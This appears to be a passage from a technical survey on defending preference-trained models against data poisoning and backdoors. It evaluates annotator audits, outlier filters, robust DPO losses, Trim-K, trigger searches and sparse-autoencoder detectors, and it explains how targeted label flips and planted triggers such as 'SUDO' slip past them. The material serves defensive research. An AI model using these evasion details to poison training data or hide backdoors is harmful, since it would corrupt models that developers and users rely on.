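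Having two vendors label the same comparisons is a good way to detect an attack concentrated on one subject, but it works poorly when the reversed labels are scattered. Suppose both vendors label the same 5,000 comparisons, and an attacker at one of them reverses 2% of the labels at random. At 63% honest agreement, the expected number of disagreements rises from 1,850 to 1,876, well within chance. If the attacker instead reversed every label on the 200 comparisons about hate speech, expected disagreements on that subject would rise from 74 to 126, an increase of more than seven standard deviations. The developer therefore has to compare the vendors' labels subject by subject. It also has to keep secret which comparisons are shared, or the attacker will avoid reversing their labels.

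A large difference between two vendors' labels wouldn't prove dishonesty. HelpSteer3's two vendors rated answers quite differently, and giving them some of the same prompts would have shown whether the cause was the annotators or the prompts. A difference also doesn't show which vendor is wrong, so the developer would need a trusted third group to label the disputed items.

Keeping records is the cheapest of the five measures, and several of the others depend on it. Many public preference datasets don't identify their annotators. Huang and colleagues had to use each rating's position in HelpSteer2's list as a stand-in for the person who gave it. A developer needs only a stable code for each worker and the vendor's promise to keep the key that matches codes to names. It can then collect everything a suspect has labeled and look for a pattern. It can also train two small reward models, one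 with the suspect's labels and one without, and compare how they score the prompts the suspect labeled.

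## Filtering preference data and training robustly

Auditing annotators does nothing against an intruder who edits labels under honest people's names. Developers can also defend against poisoned labels without knowing who entered them, by filtering the data before training, using a training method that limits the effect of false labels, or inspecting the finished model. These defenses tend to work well against the kind of error their designers assumed, but badly against an attacker who chooses labels some other way.

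### Why a false label need not stand out

An outlier filter removes training examples that look unlike the rest. A label flip is hard for it to detect because only the label changes, so the filter has to check whether the label fits the answers.

Removing labels that a reward model disagrees with also removes many honest ones. In the harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr used, a good reward model agrees with only about 74% of honest labels. If 212 of the 42,537 labels are flipped at random and a developer removes every comparison where such a model disagrees with the label, the filter removes about 157 of the flipped labels and some 11,000 honest ones. Only 1.4% of the removed comparisons are poisoned, and the dataset loses about a quarter of its comparisons.

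A filter that looks for labels that fit a model badly can miss carefully chosen flips if the model was trained on poisoned data, because the model can learn the trigger and the false labels then fit well. A filter built on an honestly trained model should catch the flips that Pathmanathan and colleagues selected before it catches others, since those flips contradict such a model the most. But a developer has only the delivered data to train on.

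The attacker may not need false labels at all. In PoisonBench's attack that inserts a name, most labels are correct.

### Tests of outlier filters

Wang and colleagues tested a filter against RankPoison, their attack that flips labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. They removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model fit worst, and trained again. The attack's effect on length shrank, but the share of harmful answers rose. The discarded examples probably included unpoisoned labels on difficult safety questions, which the model needed.

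*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test on models that generate images. In its attack, BadReward, the attacker contributes pairs of images and honest annotators label them. The attacker alters one image so slightly that it still looks ordinary to a person, but the network that turns images into features for the reward model gives it features close to those of a different picture. For example, an image of a CEO with a full head of hair can have nearly the same features as an image of a bald one. The other image in the pair is worse, so annotators prefer the altered one, and the reward model learns to favor baldness whenever the prompt mentions a CEO.

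With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack worked for most of the six associations that Duan and colleagues tried. The image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew CEOs as bald 92% of the time after DPO, up from 9%. Teaching the same model to draw cats in an anime style mostly failed, possibly because it rarely drew in that style to begin with.

Relabeling would not have exposed these pairs, because honest annotators would nearly always have confirmed the labels. In a blind study of 120 altered pairs, with three annotators for each, people preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs and flagged only one pair as anomalous.

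Duan and colleagues then tested six automatic filters. Some measured how far an image's features, or the difference in features between the two images, were from those of clean data. Mahalanobis distance does this directly, while Isolation Forest measures how easily random splits of the data separate one point from the others. The other filters used a reward model trained on clean data to look for preferred images with unusually low scores, or with an unusually small lead over the rejected image.

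| What the filter examines | Method | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | Mahalanobis distance | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image | Isolation Forest | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between images | Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between images | Isolation Forest | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Preferred image's score | Reward model | 3.0% | 8.6% |
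| Gap between scores | Reward model | 1.1% | 4.5% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, removing comparisons at random would catch 5% of the poison, and three of the six filters caught less. In a dataset of 45,000 comparisons, 900 of them poisoned, the better of the two reward-based filters would remove 77 poisoned comparisons and about 2,200 honest ones, lowering the poisoning rate only from 2% to 1.93%. The best filter in the table would lower it to 1.6%. In a related experiment where the attacker also controlled the labels, a rate of 1.5% was enough to bias a reward model strongly.

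Even these results may overstate how well the filters work. The reward-based filters relied on a model trained on data known to be clean, and a developer who suspects its vendor doesn't have such data. Duan and colleagues also note that the poisoned and clean images came from different generators, so the best filter may have worked partly by detecting which generator made an image.

Changes to a sentence are easier to notice than changes to a few pixels, so the detection rates don't carry over directly to text. But a filter that checks for odd data or wrong labels will also miss poisoned text comparisons if the text is ordinary and the label is honest.

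### Filtering by a reward model's internal features

A reward model's score shows little of why the model gave it, so a filter might do better by examining the model's internal activity. *SAFER* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses that activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a set of 16,384. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable idea. One feature, for instance, responds to text that promotes harmful or discriminatory material.

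The method trains a reward model on about 102,000 safety comparisons and finds the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rates how relevant these features are to safety, and the method keeps 32 with the top rating. A comparison scores higher the more its preferred answer activates the safe features, and the less it activates the unsafe ones, relative to the rejected answer. Comparisons with the lowest scores are the most suspect.

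Removing the lowest-scoring 4% improved reward models trained on the rest. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing 4% at random made little difference. The gains are small, and the paper gives two different figures for the larger model with 8% removed, 95.95% and 94.83%, a gap more than half the size of the best improvement.

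This experiment removed comparisons from the original datasets, which contain ordinary mistakes but no planted flips. *SAFER* doesn't report using the filter against its own attack, described earlier, which flips the highest-scoring comparisons.

The filter would probably catch those flips. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, so the comparisons with the highest scores become the ones with the lowest, and the filter removes them first. An attacker who knew about the filter would instead flip comparisons with scores near zero. This might weaken the attack, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The developer would also have to derive the features from a reward model that the attacker hadn't corrupted.

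### Losses that expect random errors

Instead of looking for false labels, a developer can train on all the data and correct for the errors it expects. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a loss called rDPO for this purpose. If the ordinary DPO loss is ℓ(z) for a label as written and ℓ(−z) for the same comparison with its label reversed, the new loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the share of labels that the developer thinks are wrong. When every label flips independently with probability ε, the errors cancel on average, and the expected loss equals the loss on the honest labels.

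Suppose annotators would all prefer answer A on 100 similar comparisons, but 30% of the labels flip at random. The dataset then has 70 votes for A and 30 for B. With ε set to 0.3, each vote counts 1.75 for its own side and −0.75 for the other. A ends up with 1.75 × 70 − 0.75 × 30 = 100 votes and B with none, so the correction recovers the original result.

An attacker who flips the same share of labels can make this correction backfire. Suppose two subjects have 100 comparisons each, and the attacker flips 30% of the total, or 60 labels, all on one subject. That subject now has 40 votes for A and 60 for B. The correction turns these into 25 and 75, enlarging the attacker's majority. The overall error rate matched the developer's assumption, but the errors weren't independent.

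In *Provably Robust DPO*'s own experiments with noisy preferences, rDPO clearly beat both ordinary DPO and cDPO, a common heuristic that treats each label as only probably right. Yang and colleagues also tested rDPO against deliberately chosen label flips. They flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which they describe as a severe stress test. They then used KL divergence to measure how much each trained model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on honest labels. A KL divergence of zero means the two models agree completely.

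When labels were flipped at random, rDPO ended at a distance of 0.010, compared with 0.041 for ordinary DPO. But when the flips were chosen to steer the model toward a target, rDPO ended at 1.079 and ordinary DPO at 0.289. By this measure, the rDPO defense made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the true flip rate.

DR-DPO, another method they tested, gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss and did about as badly, with a distance of 1.066. Once a model has begun to fit the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them have a high loss, so DR-DPO may suppress the honest labels.

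### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues' own defense doesn't guess which labels are false. It relies on their earlier result that, in a log-linear model, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The length of that shift is

s = β ‖ψ(preferred answer) − ψ(rejected answer)‖

where ψ stands for an answer's features, given the prompt. A comparison has the same s whichever answer the label favors, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label.

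Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the K comparisons with the largest s and trains on the rest. K has to be at least as large as the number of labels the attacker might have flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives less weight to the K with the largest s. Among these, the comparison at rank r gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so a larger τ brings the weights closer to 1. If K is 3 and τ is 2, the top three comparisons get weights of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61, and all others get a weight of 1.

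For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of K flips can move the training gradient further from the honest one than

C + Kδ/(N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest s among those that remain. The term Kδ/(N − K) covers false labels that survive the trimming. C is the price of the defense itself, since the remaining comparisons may pull the model in a somewhat different direction from the full dataset even when every label is honest. Soft-Trim-K has a similar guarantee.

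For example, if N is 100,000, K is 1,000, δ is 0.15 and the removed comparisons have an average s of 0.2, the surviving false labels can shift the gradient by at most 0.0015. Calculating C exactly would require the honest labels, so the paper also gives an upper limit on C that depends only on the values of s. In this example that limit is 0.0035, which brings the total to 0.005.

But ordinary DPO has a guarantee too. A thousand flips with an average s of 0.2 can shift the average gradient by at most 1,000 × 0.2/100,000, or 0.002. The total the developer can calculate for Trim-K is never smaller than this undefended limit, because it contains the same term plus two others. Trim-K improves on the undefended limit only if the true C is small (below about 0.0005 here), which requires the removed comparisons to pull in much the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem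 doesn't rank the methods.

Dividing the limit on the gradient by μ, which measures how strongly the data determine the weights, gives a limit on the finished model. A small μ makes this limit so loose that it is nearly useless, so the experiments also included versions with a quadratic penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The penalty increases μ, but it makes the model learn less from honest labels as well as false ones.

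The table shows the distances from the honestly trained model with 30% of labels flipped. "High-impact" flips are those with the largest s.

| Method | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
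| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against an attacker who flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. The targeted attacker chose comparisons on a different basis, and Trim-K removed only 42% of those flips. Trimming alone then did slightly worse than no defense, because it discarded honest comparisons and left most of the false ones.

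Against targeted flips, the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it only a little further. WDPO, a method designed for data whose preferences differ from those of the eventual users, did best. But it ended at a distance of 0.096 even when every label was honest, so it seems to resist the attacker partly by learning less from all labels, including honest ones.

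This drawback matters most at realistic poisoning rates. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. When the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, the versions with a penalty stayed closer to the honest model than ordinary DPO did. At 5%, they were further away on all three datasets. On the HH-RLHF data, for example, the distance was 0.015 for ordinary DPO and 0.039 for Trim-K with a penalty. If a developer expects at most a few percent of labels to be false, this defense could do more harm than the attack.

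Choosing K is also difficult. If K is below the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer throws away good data. With K set to 30% of the dataset, training on entirely honest labels gave a distance of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K, so the gentler version does less harm when no labels are poisoned. When the attacker had flipped 20% of the labels, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO for every K tested, from 0% to 32%. Much of this advantage again came from the penalty, which was just as strong when K was zero.

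The theory covers only log-linear models, in which s never changes. Yang and colleagues took a first step beyond them by training a neural network with eight hidden units on fixed text features. With 30% targeted flips, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with the penalty and trimming. Recalculating s every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. None of these experiments involved training a model that writes text, so the defense's effect on a real chatbot is unknown.

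The experiments also included no secret triggers, for which the guarantee is likely weakest. Honest data barely constrain what a model learns about a trigger, so μ is close to zero and the limit on how far the finished model can move is too large to rule out a backdoor.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

If poisoned data gets past the filters and the training method, the developer can still examine the trained model for backdoors. In a 2024 contest at the IEEE conference SaTML, Rando and colleagues challenged participants to find the universal jailbreak backdoors in five LLaMA-2 models they had poisoned, each with its own trigger string.

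Trying every possible string is impractical because LLaMA-2 builds text from 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. A search needs a signal that it is getting closer, such as slightly more harmful answers when part of the string is right.

Participants also had a big advantage over a real developer, because they knew that every model contained a backdoor and that the trigger was a string. A developer who searches a model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or the search was too weak. A search for strings could also miss a trigger that is a natural pattern, such as the angry requests in *GREAT*. Any aligned model may have strings that happen to weaken its refusals, so finding one doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

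The contest's most lasting contribution may be its models and datasets, which Rando and colleagues released as the first such collection. Researchers need models with known triggers to measure how often a search for them succeeds.

### Inspecting the reward model

In RLHF, the developer can inspect the reward model before using it to train a chatbot. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined one of Rando and Tramèr's models, a 7B reward model trained on 10% poisoned data. Adding "SUDO" to prompts where the model's preference had been correct reversed that preference 92.5% of the time.

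A small classifier trained to tell reversed comparisons from normal ones was right 54% of the time when it used the reward model's internal activity directly, barely better than chance. With features from a sparse autoencoder, its accuracy rose to 93%. The trigger apparently activates a small set of features that are hard to pick out in the raw activity.

The researchers also repaired the model without retraining it. They identified the 200 features that the trigger raised most and suppressed them whenever the model scored an answer. The model then preferred the right answer in 95% of the triggered comparisons it had got wrong, and it kept its correct preference in 96% of normal ones. Suppressing 200 random features fixed only 14% of the triggered comparisons, so the repair depended on which features were suppressed.

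But both methods need examples that contain the trigger. The researchers knew the word was "SUDO" and used it to build the examples for the classifier and to find the 200 features. A developer who knew the trigger could just delete the training comparisons whose prompts contain it. The repair would still help someone who had the poisoned reward model but not its training data.

A developer needs a detector that works on triggers that were not in its training data. The paper tested something similar for two other ways of reversing a reward model's preference, which need no poisoning: rewording the answers, and adding phrases such as a warning that the answer may be harmful. Accuracy fell from 95% to 73% when the rewording came from a different language model than the one used to train the detector, and from 94% to 83% with new phrases. The paper reports no such test for backdoors. Researchers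 could run one by planting several triggers in copies of the same reward model, training the detector on all but one trigger, and testing it on the one left out.

Repairing the reward model also can't undo the damage to a chatbot that has already trained against it. A developer can filter a finished model's output, but the filter has to be designed to detect the problem. Duan and colleagues tried two existing safety filters on their poisoned image models. For prompts about traffic accidents, where the attack added blood, one filter cut the share of images that both showed blood and passed from 62% to 4%, though it rejected three quarters of all the images. For the other five associations, such as bald CEOs, neither filter reduced the attack's success by more than three percentage points, because a picture of a bald person isn't unsafe.

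### What the defenses faced

The table brings together the tests in this section. In the last column, "untested" means that the experiments described here didn't cover the case.

| Defense | Tested on | Attacker | Must know in advance | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing high-loss examples | Harmlessness comparisons | Flips that lengthen answers | How much to remove | Raised the share of harmful answers |
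| Outlier and reward-score filters | Image comparisons | Altered images with honest labels | Clean data for reference | At least 76% of the poison at 5% false alarms |
| *SAFER* | Original safety comparisons | None | A trustworthy reward model | Planted flips untested |
| rDPO | Log-linear model, 160,000 comparisons | Random, high-impact and targeted flips | Share of labels flipped | Worse than plain DPO against chosen flips |
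| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Log-linear models and a tiny network | Random, high-impact and targeted flips | Upper limit on the number of flips | Most targeted flips; triggers untested |
| Trigger-search contest | Five LLaMA-2 models, 25% poison | Secret string | That a trigger string exists | Natural patterns untested |
| Sparse-autoencoder detector | One 7B reward model, 10% poison | The trigger "SUDO" | Examples containing the trigger | 7% of test comparisons; unknown triggers untested |
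| Image safety filters | Two poisoned image models | Altered images with honest labels | Which content is unwanted | Nearly all of the five harmless-looking associations |
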